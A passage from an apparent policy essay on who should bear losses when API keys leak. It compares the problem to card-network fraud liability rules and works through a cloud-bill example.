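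The insurer can't see from outside how much access a key gives, but the firm could share the key issuer's records, which show this. Linked losses would still be a problem.

### How well these cases fit leaked keys

Card networks have several advantages that the victims of a leaked key lack. A terminal records whether it read a chip or a magnetic stripe, so the network can usually tell which side lacked chip technology. Banks and shops have also agreed to the network's rules, and the network can collect the money through a chargeback without going to court. In Britain, the payment identifies both banks, and the regulator can require each to pay.

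When a key leaks, the victim often can't show which copy the thief found. An equal split of the loss is easy to apply between two banks, but a leak may involve a firm, a tool vendor, a model provider, a key issuer and a client. Splitting the loss among all of them could charge companies that had no way to prevent it.

The losses also spread to outsiders such as the client's customers. They are harder to reverse than lost money, because a bank can restore a customer's balance but nobody can take back data that a thief has copied.

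The cloud bill is the part of the loss that most resembles card fraud. The key issuer can see the charges as they build up, cancel the key and reverse the bill. A rule modeled on the chip card shift could make the issuer bear stolen charges above $5,000 if it had never offered the client a spending limit, and make the client bear them if the client had declined one. In the standard case, if the issuer had offered no limit, the rule would shift $55,000 of the $60,000 bill to the issuer. It would not shift the other $245,000 of the loss.
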